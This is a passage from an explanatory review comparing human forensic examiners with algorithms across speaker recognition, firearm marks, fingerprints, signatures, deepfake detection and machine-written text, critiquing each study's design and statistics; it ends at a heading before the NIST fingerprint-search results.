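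That conclusion covers experts and novices together. The best-documented entry by a trained examiner came from the US Secret Service, working with MIT Lincoln Laboratory. According to *USSS-MITLL 2010 Human Assisted Speaker Recognition* (Schwartz, Campbell and colleagues, 2010), the examiner marked features such as whether a speaker pronounced "pen" like "pin", considered how common each feature was in the wider population, and then rated how similar and distinctive the voices were on a scale from 0.3 to 0.9. The team took the 15-pair test because it considered the eight weeks available too short to apply its normal forensic process to 150 pairs.

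Basu and colleagues' review includes only two results that compare trained practitioners with an algorithm. In one, the Secret Service examiner's method had the same error rate as an automatic system. In the other, from the 2012 evaluation, practitioners in an entry by Saeidi and van Leeuwen had a lower equal-error rate than an automatic system.

Both results are weak evidence about the examiners' ability. Four entries in 2010 got 4 of 15 pairs wrong, and the true error rate of each on such pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 55%. NIST had also picked the pairs partly because automatic systems did badly on them, which handicaps an algorithm more than a phonetician who works differently. Schwartz and colleagues warn that nobody can fairly draw conclusions about human and machine performance from the exercise. Their automatic system also relied partly on people, since somebody had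 edited the other speaker out of the interview recordings beforehand.

Experience with listening may not be enough without the phonetic analysis. *Speaker verification by inexperienced and experienced listeners vs. speaker verification system*, a French paper on the 2010 test, reports no significant difference between the two groups of listeners. Accuracy depended much more on the pair being compared. For pairs with different speakers, the share of listeners who were right ranged from 3% to 90%.

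The 2012 test was also small. *BUT HASR'12 Experience* (Matějka, Glembek and colleagues, 2013) describes ten listeners, mostly engineers with no forensic training, who judged up to 20 pairs of recordings and could look at an automatic system's score. The system was right on 70% or 75% of the pairs, depending on how the team had prepared the recordings. Seven listeners did worse than 70%, but one, a speaker-recognition researcher, got 16 of 18 right. The team spent only minutes on each pair and stressed that the sample was too small for statistical significance.

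NIST's own analysis of these tests, *Human Assisted Speaker Recognition* (Greenberg, Martin and Przybocki, 2012), concluded that strong machine results do not make a system ready for any particular use, and that the assumption that humans do better needs qualifying.

### Examiners and current systems

Automatic systems have changed technology twice since the one the Secret Service team used in 2010, and Basu and colleagues report substantial gains each time. An examiner who matched a 2010 system might therefore be much less accurate than a current system, unless examiners' methods have improved as much. A search found no tests published from 2024 to 2026 that gave trained voice examiners and current systems the same pairs of recordings.

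The closest study is *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), which tested two Czech examiners on synthetic speech. Both first listened without forensic tools. One then analysed 20 Czech recordings using speaker-comparison software and a genuine sample of each speaker's voice. The task concerned fake voices, though, not which of two real people was speaking.

The study also suggests why the missing test is hard to run. Only three people in the Czech Republic routinely did this kind of speaker comparison at the time, so two examiners were most of the national profession. A useful test would need examiners from several countries, but each would have to work in a language they know well, so they would not all hear the same recordings. Each examiner would also need weeks to compare enough pairs. Until someone organises such a test, the evidence supports preferring a validated algorithm to a judge's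 ear, but does not show whether the algorithm is more accurate than a phonetician.

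## Fired cartridge cases, fingerprints and handwriting on the same items

Mattijssen, Witteman and colleagues (2020), in *Firearm examination*, compared a computer method with firearm examiners from 32 forensic institutes on the same 48 sets of cartridge cases. The computer made fewer false identifications, while the examiners made slightly fewer false exclusions. However, only 12 of the 48 sets contained cases fired from different guns, so the test provides little evidence of how often the computer would wrongly link a case to a gun.

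### The marks and the examiners

When a gun fires, the firing pin dents the primer, a small metal cap in the base of the cartridge. Pressure then drives the cartridge case back against the breechface, the metal wall behind it, which presses its pattern into the primer. Examiners compare both marks to judge whether two cases came from the same gun.

Each set contained one questioned case and two reference cases fired from a single gun. When the questioned case came from a different gun, both guns were of the same calibre and make and fired the same brand of ammunition, so nobody could rule out a match from obvious differences.

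The researchers sent out 54 sets and later dropped six. They dropped three because they discovered, after sending them out, that the guns had different breechfaces but had all been fired with the same firing pin, so the two marks had different correct answers. They dropped the other three because they had no comparable guns from which to set a threshold for the computer.

Of the 73 answer forms received, 69 came from individuals and 4 from institutes that could divide the work among their staff. The individuals had an average of 13 years' experience, and all but four were fully qualified. They had about four months to finish.

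Every participant worked from resin copies of the cases, because two cases from one gun can carry marks of different clarity, and laboratories that receive different originals may face tests of different difficulty. Law and Morris (2021), in *Evaluating firearm examiner conclusion variability using cartridge case reproductions*, used plastic copies for the same reason, and their examiners still reached different conclusions on identical evidence.

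### How the computer compared two surfaces

The computer method had six steps:

1. A microscope measured the height of the surface at points a few thousandths of a millimetre apart, producing a three-dimensional map of each mark.
2. A person cropped each map so that it contained only the breechface mark or only the firing-pin mark.
3. A filter removed the overall curve of the surface and the finest measurement noise. For breechface marks, it kept features between about 16 and 250 thousandths of a millimetre across.
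4. The program shifted and rotated one map over the other and calculated the correlation between their heights at each position. The highest correlation became the similarity score. A score of 1 means a perfect match in shape, and 0 means no relationship.
5. The program scored the questioned case against both reference cases and kept the higher score, because an examiner would also look for the best agreement.
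6. It compared that score with a threshold halfway between two other numbers: the score of the two reference cases against each other, and the average score of different-source pairs from guns of the same calibre and make.

Suppose the two reference cases score 0.70 against each other and different-source pairs average 0.20. The threshold is then 0.45, and a questioned case that scores 0.52 counts as same-source.

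The researchers would have preferred likelihood ratios to this threshold, but they had too few cartridge cases of each type to calculate them reliably. Because the threshold is a halfway point, it ignores how widely the scores vary. The different-source average also came from the test set, which may have slightly improved the computer's results.

### Error rates on both sides

For each mark, the examiners said whether it supported the same gun or a different one, how strongly, and whether they would report that decision in casework or call the comparison inconclusive. Researchers can therefore score every decision, or only those the examiners would have reported.

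| Mark and error | Computer | Examiners, all decisions | Examiners, decisions they would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breechface, false identification | 1 of 12 (8.3%) | 101 of 733 (13.8%) | 52 of 466 (11.2%) |
| Breechface, false exclusion | 2 of 36 (5.6%) | 97 of 2,106 (4.6%) | 48 of 1,683 (2.9%) |
| Firing pin, false identification | 0 of 12 (0%) | 98 of 774 (12.7%) | 56 of 461 (12.1%) |
| Firing pin, false exclusion | 2 of 36 (5.6%) | 114 of 2,401 (4.7%) | 55 of 1,968 (2.8%) |

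On breechface marks, whether the computer or the examiners were more accurate overall depends on which of the examiners' decisions are counted. The computer was wrong on 6.25% of the sets. The examiners were wrong on 7.0% of all their decisions, but on only 4.7% of those they would have reported. On firing-pin marks, the computer's overall error rate was lower either way, but only slightly (4.2% against 4.6%) when the examiners could hold back doubtful answers.

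These overall rates also depend on the mix of same-source and different-source sets. Three quarters of the sets were same-source, and the examiners did better on those. If both kinds of set counted equally, the examiners' error rate on breechface marks would rise to 9.2%, compared with 6.9% for the computer.

The computer and the examiners both did better when they combined the two marks. The computer counted a set as inconclusive if its two decisions conflicted, which happened three times. On the other 45 sets, it made one false exclusion and no false identifications. The examiners' combined decisions had a false identification rate of 11.8% and a false exclusion rate of 2.8%.

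However, zero errors in 11 or 12 sets is weak evidence. A method that wrongly matched one different-source set in five would still have about a 7% chance of getting all 12 right. The examiners' rate is based on hundreds of answers, but all to the same 12 sets, so it shows how a large group handled those sets and much less about different-source comparisons in general.

The conditions probably favoured the computer. It used measurements of the cartridge cases, while the examiners used resin copies, on which marks are somewhat harder to see. In casework, examiners can also use other marks and usually have a colleague check the result. In this study, the researchers scratched out the aperture shear marks (scrapes that form when the primer drags against the edge of the firing-pin hole) because they were often prominent and the computer was not comparing them.

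The computer had to decide on every mark, but the examiners could say that a mark had no usable features, and did so in 17% of their breechface comparisons and 7% of their firing-pin comparisons. Mattijssen and colleagues therefore thought it fairer to use all the examiners' decisions in the comparison, but acknowledged that the examiners still had some advantage from being able to skip hard marks.

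### What the examiners held back

In about 80% of the inconclusive judgements, the examiner's underlying decision was correct. Mattijssen and colleagues concluded that examiners are reluctant to commit and that courts lose useful information as a result. They also suggested that on difficult comparisons, examiners seemed more certain of their wrong decisions than of their right ones.

The published counts do not support that second reading well. Most decisions of any kind were correct, so most of the withheld ones were bound to be correct too. A better measure is the share of each kind that the examiners withheld:

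| Breechface decision | Total | Withheld as inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct identification | 2,009 | 374 (19%) |
| False identification | 101 | 49 (49%) |
| Correct exclusion | 632 | 218 (34%) |
| False exclusion | 97 | 49 (51%) |

Examiners withheld about half of their false identifications but fewer than a fifth of their correct ones, and the pattern was much the same for firing-pin marks. Their doubts were therefore informative, although acting on them also meant withholding some correct answers.

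Scoring rules can hide this benefit. Withholding doubtful answers cut the number of false identifications on breechface marks from 101 to 52, but the rate fell only from 13.8% to 11.2%, because many correct exclusions also dropped out of the calculation. As a share of all 876 possible answers on different-source sets across the 73 forms, false identifications fell from 11.5% to 5.9%.

Individual examiners' overall error rates ranged from 0% to 24%, and the share of marks on which they would have reported a decision ranged from 6% to 100%. Cautious examiners did not always make fewer mistakes. As with the face examiners, how the computer compares with the group's average is a poor guide to whether it would beat the particular examiner who testifies.

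### Overconfidence

Examiners rated the strength of their decisions on a six-grade scale from "weak" to "extremely strong" support, with a range of numbers for each grade. For a same-source decision, "strong support" meant that the examiner would expect between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 shots from other guns to show such similarity. This corresponds roughly to a likelihood ratio between 1,000 and 10,000.

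The researchers could check these statements against the number of errors. If a likelihood ratio (LR) is correct, then in a test with 36 same-source and 12 different-source sets

expected share of same-source decisions that are wrong = 1 ÷ (3 × LR + 1).

For a likelihood ratio of 10, that is about 3%. For a ratio of 1,000, it is about one in 3,000.

On 21 of the 73 forms, the examiners said that they had used the numbers. For most grades, a much larger share of their decisions were wrong than the formula predicts, especially for different-source decisions. They made fewer errors when they claimed a common source more strongly, so they could tell clearer matches from doubtful ones, but they overestimated the strength of both. The researchers found no such relationship for different-source decisions.

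The breechface counts give a rough likelihood ratio of about 10, because examiners made identifications that they would have reported in 62% of their possible answers on same-source sets and 6% on different-source sets. That is much lower than the 97 that Aggadi and colleagues calculated for bullets in the FBI/Ames study, perhaps because this test used resin copies and left out some marks. Mattijssen and colleagues recommend studying whether regular feedback on test results would make examiners' statements more accurate.

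The computer gave no likelihood ratios, so the study cannot show whether it would have stated the strength of evidence better than the examiners. The computer's scores agreed only weakly with the examiners' ratings. On same-source sets, the average correlation was 0.38 for breechface marks and 0.32 for firing-pin marks, and on different-source sets it was close to zero. One likely reason is that the score averages similarity over the whole mark, whereas an examiner can concentrate on a few distinctive features.

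### Every pair against every other pair

An earlier study by the same Dutch group ran a 3D algorithm on a far larger number of comparisons. It used only aperture shear marks from 9 mm Glock pistols. *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* tabulates the results:

| True state | Called same-source | Called different-source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-source | 198 | 2 | 200 |
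| Different-source | 999 | 78,601 | 79,600 |
| Total | 1,197 | 78,603 | 79,800 |

The totals fit a collection of 400 cartridge cases, two from each of 200 pistols, each compared with all the others (400 × 399 ÷ 2 = 79,800). The algorithm found 99% of the same-source pairs and falsely matched 1.3% of the different-source pairs. Yet 999 of its 1,197 identifications, or 83%, were wrong.

The cause is prevalence, as there were 398 different-source pairs for every same-source pair. With the same two error rates, the share of wrong identifications would change completely in a different set of cases:

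| Same-source pairs : different-source pairs | Share of identifications that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 3 : 1, as in the test of 73 examiners | 0.4% |
| 1 : 1 | 1.3% |
| 1 : 398, as in the all-pairs test | 83% |

The last row resembles a database search, the main way firearms laboratories have used computer comparison so far. If police compared a cartridge case from a shooting with 10,000 cases from other Glocks, a 1.3% rate would produce about 125 false matches and at most a few true ones. The scores are therefore better suited to drawing up a short list for an examiner than to treating any single match as an identification. In the all-pairs test, the false identification rate would have to fall below about 0.25% for most identifications to be correct.

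The 79,600 different-source pairs also provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would. Each cartridge case appears in 398 of them, so a single case with a common-looking mark could account for many false matches. All the guns were Glocks, so the false match rate may not hold for other makes. It also can't be compared directly with the examiners' false identification rate from the 48 sets, because those sets covered different marks and a range of guns.

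### Untrained people and an algorithm

A later experiment appears to favour human judgement. Cuellar, Gonzalez and Dror (2022), in *Human and machine similarity judgments in forensic firearm comparisons*, used 40 pairs of flat photographs of cartridge cases fired from 12 pistols. An algorithm had already scored every possible pair in the collection by correlation, much like the method above. The researchers picked ten pairs at random from each of four groups:

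| Group | Algorithm's view | Average rating by people (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Same gun, top quarter of scores | clearly alike | 65.5 |
| Same gun, bottom quarter of scores | not very alike | 50.3 |
| Different guns, top quarter of scores | fairly alike | 29.6 |
| Different guns, bottom quarter of scores | not alike | 28.7 |

The algorithm's scores for the two middle groups overlapped, so it could not reliably separate them. The 120 people who rated all four groups could, on average, tell the two middle groups apart. Another 120 people who saw only those two groups gave similar ratings, 49.0 for the same gun and 27.6 for different guns. The researchers concluded that untrained people were better than the algorithm at telling matches from non-matches.

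That conclusion is much too strong given the study's design. The middle groups contained the algorithm's lowest-scoring matches and highest-scoring non-matches, so it was bound to do badly on them. The ArcFace network was at the same disadvantage when researchers used it to find difficult faces. People also saw the whole image, including the firing-pin mark, while the algorithm used only the breechface area.

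The averages are also a poor guide to individual decisions. Ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 25 to 28 points, larger than the gap between the middle groups. The researchers reported no error rates for people at any threshold, so the number of pairs a typical participant would have misclassified is unknown.

The participants were online workers, not firearm examiners. They earned a few dollars and spent an average of 12 or 18.5 minutes on the task, depending on the experiment. An examiner would study the actual cases under a microscope for much longer. The results show that the photographs contained useful information that this algorithm missed. The researchers left the comparison with trained examiners to later work.

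They also mention a 2021 study by Hofmann and Nally, in which an algorithm outperformed trained examiners on the same bullets. They attribute the algorithm's advantage to inconclusive answers, which caused problems only for the examiners.

### When a machine judges fingerprint quality

In fingerprint work, an examiner often decides whether a latent print is good enough to use and marks its features, and software then searches a database and returns the most similar prints. A test of the search therefore partly measures how well the examiner prepared the print.

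In work published in 2017, researchers at NIST and Michigan State University compared examiners with an algorithm at judging the quality of latent prints. They had 31 examiners rate prints and used the ratings to train the algorithm. They then checked how well the examiners' and the algorithm's ratings predicted whether an automated search would find the correct finger. The algorithm did slightly better than the average of the examiners.

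The standard suits a laboratory that wants to know which prints are worth sending to an automated search. It is less suitable for deciding whether a print is good enough for an examiner to compare by eye, because the answer key comes from the search software. As with any machine-made answer key, an algorithm is not marked down for errors it shares with the software that produced the key.

Rating quality is also only a preliminary step. In the test, neither the examiners nor the algorithm had to decide whether two prints came from the same finger.

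### Forged and disguised signatures

Handwriting is harder to compare than cartridge cases in one way, because the writer may be trying to mislead. A forger tries to imitate someone else's signature, and someone who plans to deny a signature later may disguise it so that it does not look like their usual one. The 2010 software competition 4NSigComp2010 included both forged and disguised signatures for this reason.

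The mix of signatures in a test can decide whether software or a human expert scores higher. Software that accepts a signature only if it closely resembles known examples might accept 45 of 50 ordinary genuine signatures and reject 45 of 50 forgeries, for an accuracy of 90%. If the test added 50 genuine but disguised signatures and the software rejected 40 of them, its accuracy would drop to 67%. A document examiner, a specialist in handwriting and signatures, might call most of the disguised signatures inconclusive. The examiner's result would look better or worse than the software's depending on how the testers score inconclusive answers.

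The study of handwriting examiners by Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues tested only people, so its error rates cannot be compared directly with those of signature software tested on other samples. A direct comparison would need to test examiners and software on the same genuine, forged and disguised signatures, all written while researchers watched, and give both the same known examples.

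## Synthetic media and machine-written text

Software can now produce a whole face, voice, video or essay, so the question is now whether an item is genuine rather than who made it. Images, video and audio made or altered with AI are called deepfakes. The programs that make them are generators, and the algorithms that look for them are detectors. A detector or an examiner can miss a fake, or raise a false alarm by calling a genuine item fake.

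The material changes much faster here than in fingerprint or face comparison, because companies release new generators every few months and each may leave different traces. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) describes the risk for a news desk or social media platform that sets a detector's threshold once and leaves it there. The detector still looks reliable on familiar generators but misses more and more images from newer ones. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) measured this on images from 2023 to 2025. Detectors' performance fell by roughly 16% to 36%, mainly because they missed more fakes. False alarms stayed about level, so a laboratory that tested its detector only on genuine images would not have noticed the decline.

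### Fakes collected online

The best-known test of this problem is *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, by Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025). They gathered items that people flagged as suspicious in 2024, on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free detection service for journalists and fact-checkers that later opened to the public. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

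The researchers had not made the items themselves, so three experienced labellers and four machine-learning interns labelled them. They searched for the original source of each item, read fact-checkers' articles and looked for signs of manipulation, such as lips out of sync with the voice. If they could not tell whether an item was real, they marked it "unknown" and left it out of the test.

Audio was the hardest to label, because a skilled impersonator can sound like a cloned voice. When the sources did not establish whether a recording was fake, the team labeled it fake only if they heard signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake. The commercial detectors were therefore scored partly against labels that depended on their own output, which Chandra and colleagues think probably explains their strong results on audio.

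| Medium | AUC of three open-source detectors on earlier tests | AUC of the same detectors on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Accuracy of the best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 78% |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 89% |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 82% |

The paper reports that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the video scores in its table imply a fall of about 41%. Guessing scores 0.5, so a detector that loses half of a near-perfect score can barely tell real from fake. Retraining on part of the new collection recovered much of the loss for video and audio, where the best open-source detectors reached 75% and 86% accuracy, close to the commercial ones. The best commercial image detector was almost always right when it labelled an image fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

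Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained forensic analysts are at least 90% accurate and conclude that commercial detectors do not yet match them, but no analyst took the test. The head of the labelling team relabelled a random sample of about a tenth of the items and disagreed with the first label on 6.6% of videos, 7.9% of audio items and 9% of images. Because trained people disagreed on fewer than 10% of items, the researchers reasoned that a detector should be able to get at least 90% right.

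The 90% figure measures agreement, and two people who follow the same guide can make the same mistake. Most disagreements were over whether an item was "unknown", and the two labels contradicted each other on at most 2.1% of videos. Removing the unknowns also removed the items that people found hardest, but kept those that were hard only for detectors. The labellers could search the web for the original speech or photograph, while the detectors had only the file. The 90% is therefore an estimate for people with time and an internet connection, and is weak evidence of how well they can spot a fake by looking at it.

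### Newer videos

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made their own fakes for *DF26*, so they did not need labellers to identify them. They used seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 to produce 2,420 five-second clips of one person speaking, matched to 271 real clips. They then tested nine published detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on a benchmark of older types of fake, but from 0.44 to 0.70 on the new clips.

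About 118 student volunteers judged a sample of the clips without sound. They recognised 76.0% of the real clips and 52.6% of the fakes. Because they called 24% of the real clips fake, they would have caught only about 24% of the fakes if they could not tell the difference, so the researchers understate the result when they describe it as barely above chance. Treating the students' judgements as one set of yes-or-no answers gives an AUC of about 0.64, higher than eight of the nine detectors.

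People and detectors also had trouble with different generators. The students caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine, but eight of the nine detectors scored below 0.5 on them, meaning they tended to rate the real clips as more suspicious than the fake ones. The students caught only 25.2% of the clips from LTX 2.3, a generator that can build a video from a real first frame. That is about the rate at which they mistook real clips for fakes. The detectors scored between 0.61 and 0.84 on the same clips.

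Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from a single new generator. Its AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on Grok Imagine and from 0.77 to 0.96 on Google's Veo 3.1, but did not improve on Kling 3.0. Retraining it on clips from a different generator lowered its average score. Retraining can improve a detector, but it is hard to predict which new fakes it will catch.

In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), a new image detector had an average AUC of 0.96 over 33 generators and 0.93 on the 14 most recent, where its strongest competitor scored 0.89. The AUC does not measure accuracy at the fixed threshold a news desk relies on.

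### Untrained viewers and professionals

Older tests usually favoured the detectors. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) cites research on the FakeAVCeleb video collection in which detectors were right 87.5% to 97.5% of the time and people 63.3%. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviewed nine studies of fake face images and found that untrained people often did little better than guessing on the high-quality ones. By contrast, *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) describes human detection as robust. However, the study averaged many viewers' ratings of each video before comparing them with the detectors, so its result applies to a group of viewers rather than an individual.

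People have become more suspicious of voice recordings but no better at finding fakes. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) tested 1,768 listeners on 138 systems for generating or converting speech. The listeners caught 71.2% of the fakes, compared with 72.9% in a similar study from 2021, but recognised only 64.1% of the genuine recordings, down from 72.7%. Unlike with the new videos, people and detectors seem to struggle with the same fake voices, according to a 2022 experiment described in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026).

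Working with images professionally may not help people much in spotting AI-generated ones. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US government analysts in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*. The analysts were right 72% of the time, while members of the public had scored about 75% on the larger set from which the images came. Half an hour of training raised the analysts' accuracy by 9 percentage points, mostly because they mistook fewer real photographs for fakes. Before training, analysts with no experience of digital forensics scored 63% and the others about 74%, but each group had only around ten people. The training taught signs such as malformed hands and waxy skin, and this knowledge could go out of date, as a detector's does. The study did not test a detector on the same images.

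### Expert readers of machine-written text

The best-known result on detecting machine-written text favours people. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave five readers 300 English articles. Half came from US publications such as the Associated Press and National Geographic. Language models wrote the other half, each from the title and subtitle of a real one. For the last of five batches of 60, the researchers told OpenAI's o1-pro model to avoid the signs of AI writing that the readers had said they looked for.

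The five were experts in a limited sense. Most were editors, writers or proofreaders who used language models every day or every week. The researchers gave them no training or feedback, but did select them for accuracy. One had excelled in a pilot study. Ten more people with similar backgrounds tried five hard articles, and five of them got at least four right. Those five then judged the rest of the first batch, and four reached the required 90%. Six of the ten frequent users therefore failed to qualify, so the paper's title is too broad. The screening batch also counts towards the 300 articles, which probably makes the experts look slightly more accurate than they are.

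| Judge | AI articles caught | Human articles called AI |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five experts | 99.3% | 0% |
| Average of the five experts judged singly | 86.9% | 5.6% |
| Expert who caught the fewest | 59.3% | 2% |
| Pangram, a commercial detector | 98.0% | 2% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 85.3% | 0.7% |
| Binoculars, an open-source detector | 66.7% | 1.3% |

The majority vote of the five experts misclassified one article in 300, but no single expert caught as many AI articles as Pangram. The expert who caught the fewest took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, and caught none of the 30 AI articles in the last batch. The other four outvoted this reader because they relied on other clues, such as invented names or quotations that all sounded alike. A school that asks one experienced teacher about an essay runs a much higher risk of a false accusation than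 the vote's error rate suggests.

People without this experience do far worse. Four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 56.7% of the AI articles in the first batch and called 51.7% of the human ones AI, about what guessing would produce. Their average confidence was nevertheless 4 out of 5. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people rated machine-written and human-written news almost identically. Teaching experience is not enough either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. The detectors in that study also did only slightly better than chance.

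### Language models as detectors

Russell and colleagues also tested language models as detectors. Their best attempt gave GPT-4o a guide based on the experts' clues. It detected 78% of the AI articles but mislabeled 10.7% of the human ones as AI, and it detected only one of the 30 AI articles in the last batch.

Less than two years later, the three researchers and nine others reported a reversal in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). They tested models on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, one document at a time, with simple instructions and no examples. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as a newer version of Pangram. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English, and Pangram flagged none. On a smaller sample, accuracy at judging who wrote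 the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so improvements in AI help detection as well as forgery.

Text that a person drafted and a model polished is still difficult to classify, and Fable 5.2 got 81% of such cases right. That score depends on the definition of AI prose, which in one collection includes any text in which a model has changed about 2% of the words. The researchers also tested 1,000 news articles published after the models came out, in case the models had seen the older texts in training. They did not know who had written the articles, so they treated Pangram's classifications as the correct answers. The models matched Pangram 93% to 98% of the time, which shows consistency between algorithms more than accuracy. The study compares models with detectors, not with people, so it doesn't show whether Russell's experts could still recognise text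 from the latest models.

The models could sometimes name a human author too, which is closer to the usual forensic question. Without a list of candidates, Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews of scientific papers. It relies on having been trained on the author's other writing, so it would probably be little help with an anonymous threat from someone who has published nothing. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified none of the writers when given 91 stories by people unfamiliar to it.

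### A weak comparison

Digital forensics also covers the contents of computers and phones. Sudhakaran and Kshetri (2026), in *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators*, compared ChatGPT with forensic researchers from their laboratory at the Florida Institute of Technology. The tasks were finding malware in copies of computer memory, tracing the sender of a phishing email, rebuilding a timeline from incomplete phone data, checking whether a video was genuine and spotting insider threats in device logs. The study is poor evidence for their conclusion that ChatGPT makes misleading errors and that human oversight remains crucial, though the conclusion may be true.

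The panel that examined the material and the researchers who judged ChatGPT's answers came from the same laboratory, so a disagreement could easily count against the software even if the panel was wrong. The study used only about 20 cases or prompts. Although the paper says it quantifies errors, it gives no error rate for either side, only descriptions such as "very superficial".

The instructions were also uneven. The prompt told ChatGPT to "determine the attacker's identity" from the technical data in an email's header. The human investigator was free to decline, and answered that a header alone cannot establish identity. The paper treats that answer as correct.

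The malware task used 20 copies of computer memory, 10 infected and 10 clean, so the researchers could have counted how many of each ChatGPT and the investigators got wrong. Those counts would have been useful, though 10 clean copies are too few to estimate a false alarm rate precisely. Sudhakaran and Kshetri also report that people and ChatGPT working together did better than either alone in all five scenarios, but they give no counts to support this.

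## Error rates measured separately, and errors in casework

Most evidence about forensic accuracy comes from tests of either examiners or algorithms, not both. Researchers have tested fingerprint and firearms examiners on thousands of pairs of samples without running an algorithm on the same pairs, and NIST tests fingerprint search software without giving examiners the same task. Police and court records add the mistakes that came to light in real cases. These figures are not directly comparable because each measures something different.

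### Fingerprint examiners

The FBI committee that reviewed the Madrid error asked for a test of fingerprint examiners, which Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues reported in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011). They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs each from a pool of 744 pairs, 520 of them same-source. To find difficult different-source pairs, they searched an FBI database of 58 million people for prints that resembled the latent ones. Each examiner first saw the latent print alone and decided whether it was good enough to use, then saw the second print. Examiners could not go back to earlier pairs.

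Five examiners made the six false identifications mentioned earlier, a rate of 0.1%. No two examiners made the same error, so a second examiner working independently would probably have caught them all. False exclusions were much more common. Examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of the same-source pairs they compared, and 85% of them did so at least once. Yet 65% of the participants said they knew of no false exclusion they had made since their training. Examiners can therefore learn little from their own experience about how often they make this mistake.

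By 2022 the FBI had a newer and larger search system, which can find closer look-alikes, so researchers wanted to know whether false identifications had become more common. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports on 14,224 answers from 156 examiners, who were each assigned 20 same-source and 80 different-source pairs.

| True state | Identified | Excluded | Inconclusive | Print judged unusable |
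|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-source | 62.6% | 4.2% | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Different-source | 0.2% | 69.8% | 12.9% | 17.2% |

The researchers found no evidence that false identifications had increased. However, the 2011 figures leave out prints that the examiner judged unusable, while the table counts every answer. Without the unusable prints, the 2022 rate of false exclusions would rise from 4.2% to about 5%, closer to the earlier 7.5%.

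One examiner made most of the false identifications in the 2022 test. The published rate of 0.2% corresponds to roughly 23 errors, so this examiner probably made a dozen or more on about 80 different-source pairs. The rate for the other 155 examiners was 0.1% or less. Without that one examiner, the published rate would have been less than half as high.

### Firearms examiners

Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) explain in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* how the researchers made the FBI/Ames study difficult. They used mostly new guns with barrels and slides made one after another, because parts cut by the same tool can leave similar marks. The ammunition had steel cartridge cases, which take marks less clearly than brass. Each set contained one questioned item and two from a known gun, and in about a third of the sets all three came from the same gun. The researchers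 asked participants not to consult colleagues or use their laboratory's usual checks.

The 173 examiners compared 4,320 sets of bullets and 4,320 sets of cartridge cases. The estimated false identification rates were 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, and the false exclusion rates were 2.87% and 1.87%.

About 80% of the examiners made no errors on bullets, and a similar share made none on cartridge cases. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the same data, reports 112 errors in all, 33 of them made by six examiners. The worst result on different-source bullets was four false identifications in 18 sets.

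The usual formula for a margin of error assumes that every examiner is equally likely to make a mistake. That was clearly untrue in this study, so Monson and colleagues used a model that gives each examiner a separate error rate. They estimated that the average false identification rate for bullets was between 0.31% and 1.42%. They warn that this range is for the group as a whole, and that any one examiner's rate could fall outside it.

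The choice of guns affects the measured error rate as much as the choice of examiners. In a test that Monson and colleagues cite, examiners compared bullets from 30 Beretta barrels, also made one after another. The false identification rate was 0.08%, about an eighth of the FBI/Ames figure.

*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (Hicklin, Parks and colleagues, 2024) examines how the material being compared affects examiners' decisions. In the study, 49 examiners made 3,156 comparisons with bullets of varying quality, including damaged ones, from several types of gun and ammunition. The worse the questioned bullet, the more often examiners answered "inconclusive". They correctly excluded different-source bullets more often when the guns were of different models. When one gun had fired two types of ammunition, they often wrongly concluded that the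 bullets came from different guns.

Decisions also varied a good deal between gun models and between participants. The researchers advise against summarising their results with overall rates, because these would mainly reflect the mix of bullets they chose. The same objection applies to the 0.66%, even though courts take it to describe the profession as a whole.

### Software that searches fingerprint files

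NIST's corresponding test for algorithms, the *Evaluation of Latent Friction Ridge Technology* (2020), covers software that turns a latent print into a template and searches a database for a match. ("Friction ridges" are the raised lines on fingers and palms.) Companies submit their programs, and NIST tests them without the rest of the system that a police force would use.

NIST searches for each latent print among fingerprints from its true source and about 1.6 million other people. It counts misses in two ways. The simpler measure counts a miss when the true source does not come first in the list of candidates. For the stricter measure, NIST repeats the searches with the true source removed and sets a threshold that the best wrong candidate's score exceeds in only 1% of them. A search then counts as a miss if the true source scores below that threshold.

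NIST's *ELFT Report Card* (2026) gives the results for a program that the Slovak company Innovatrics submitted in July 2026:

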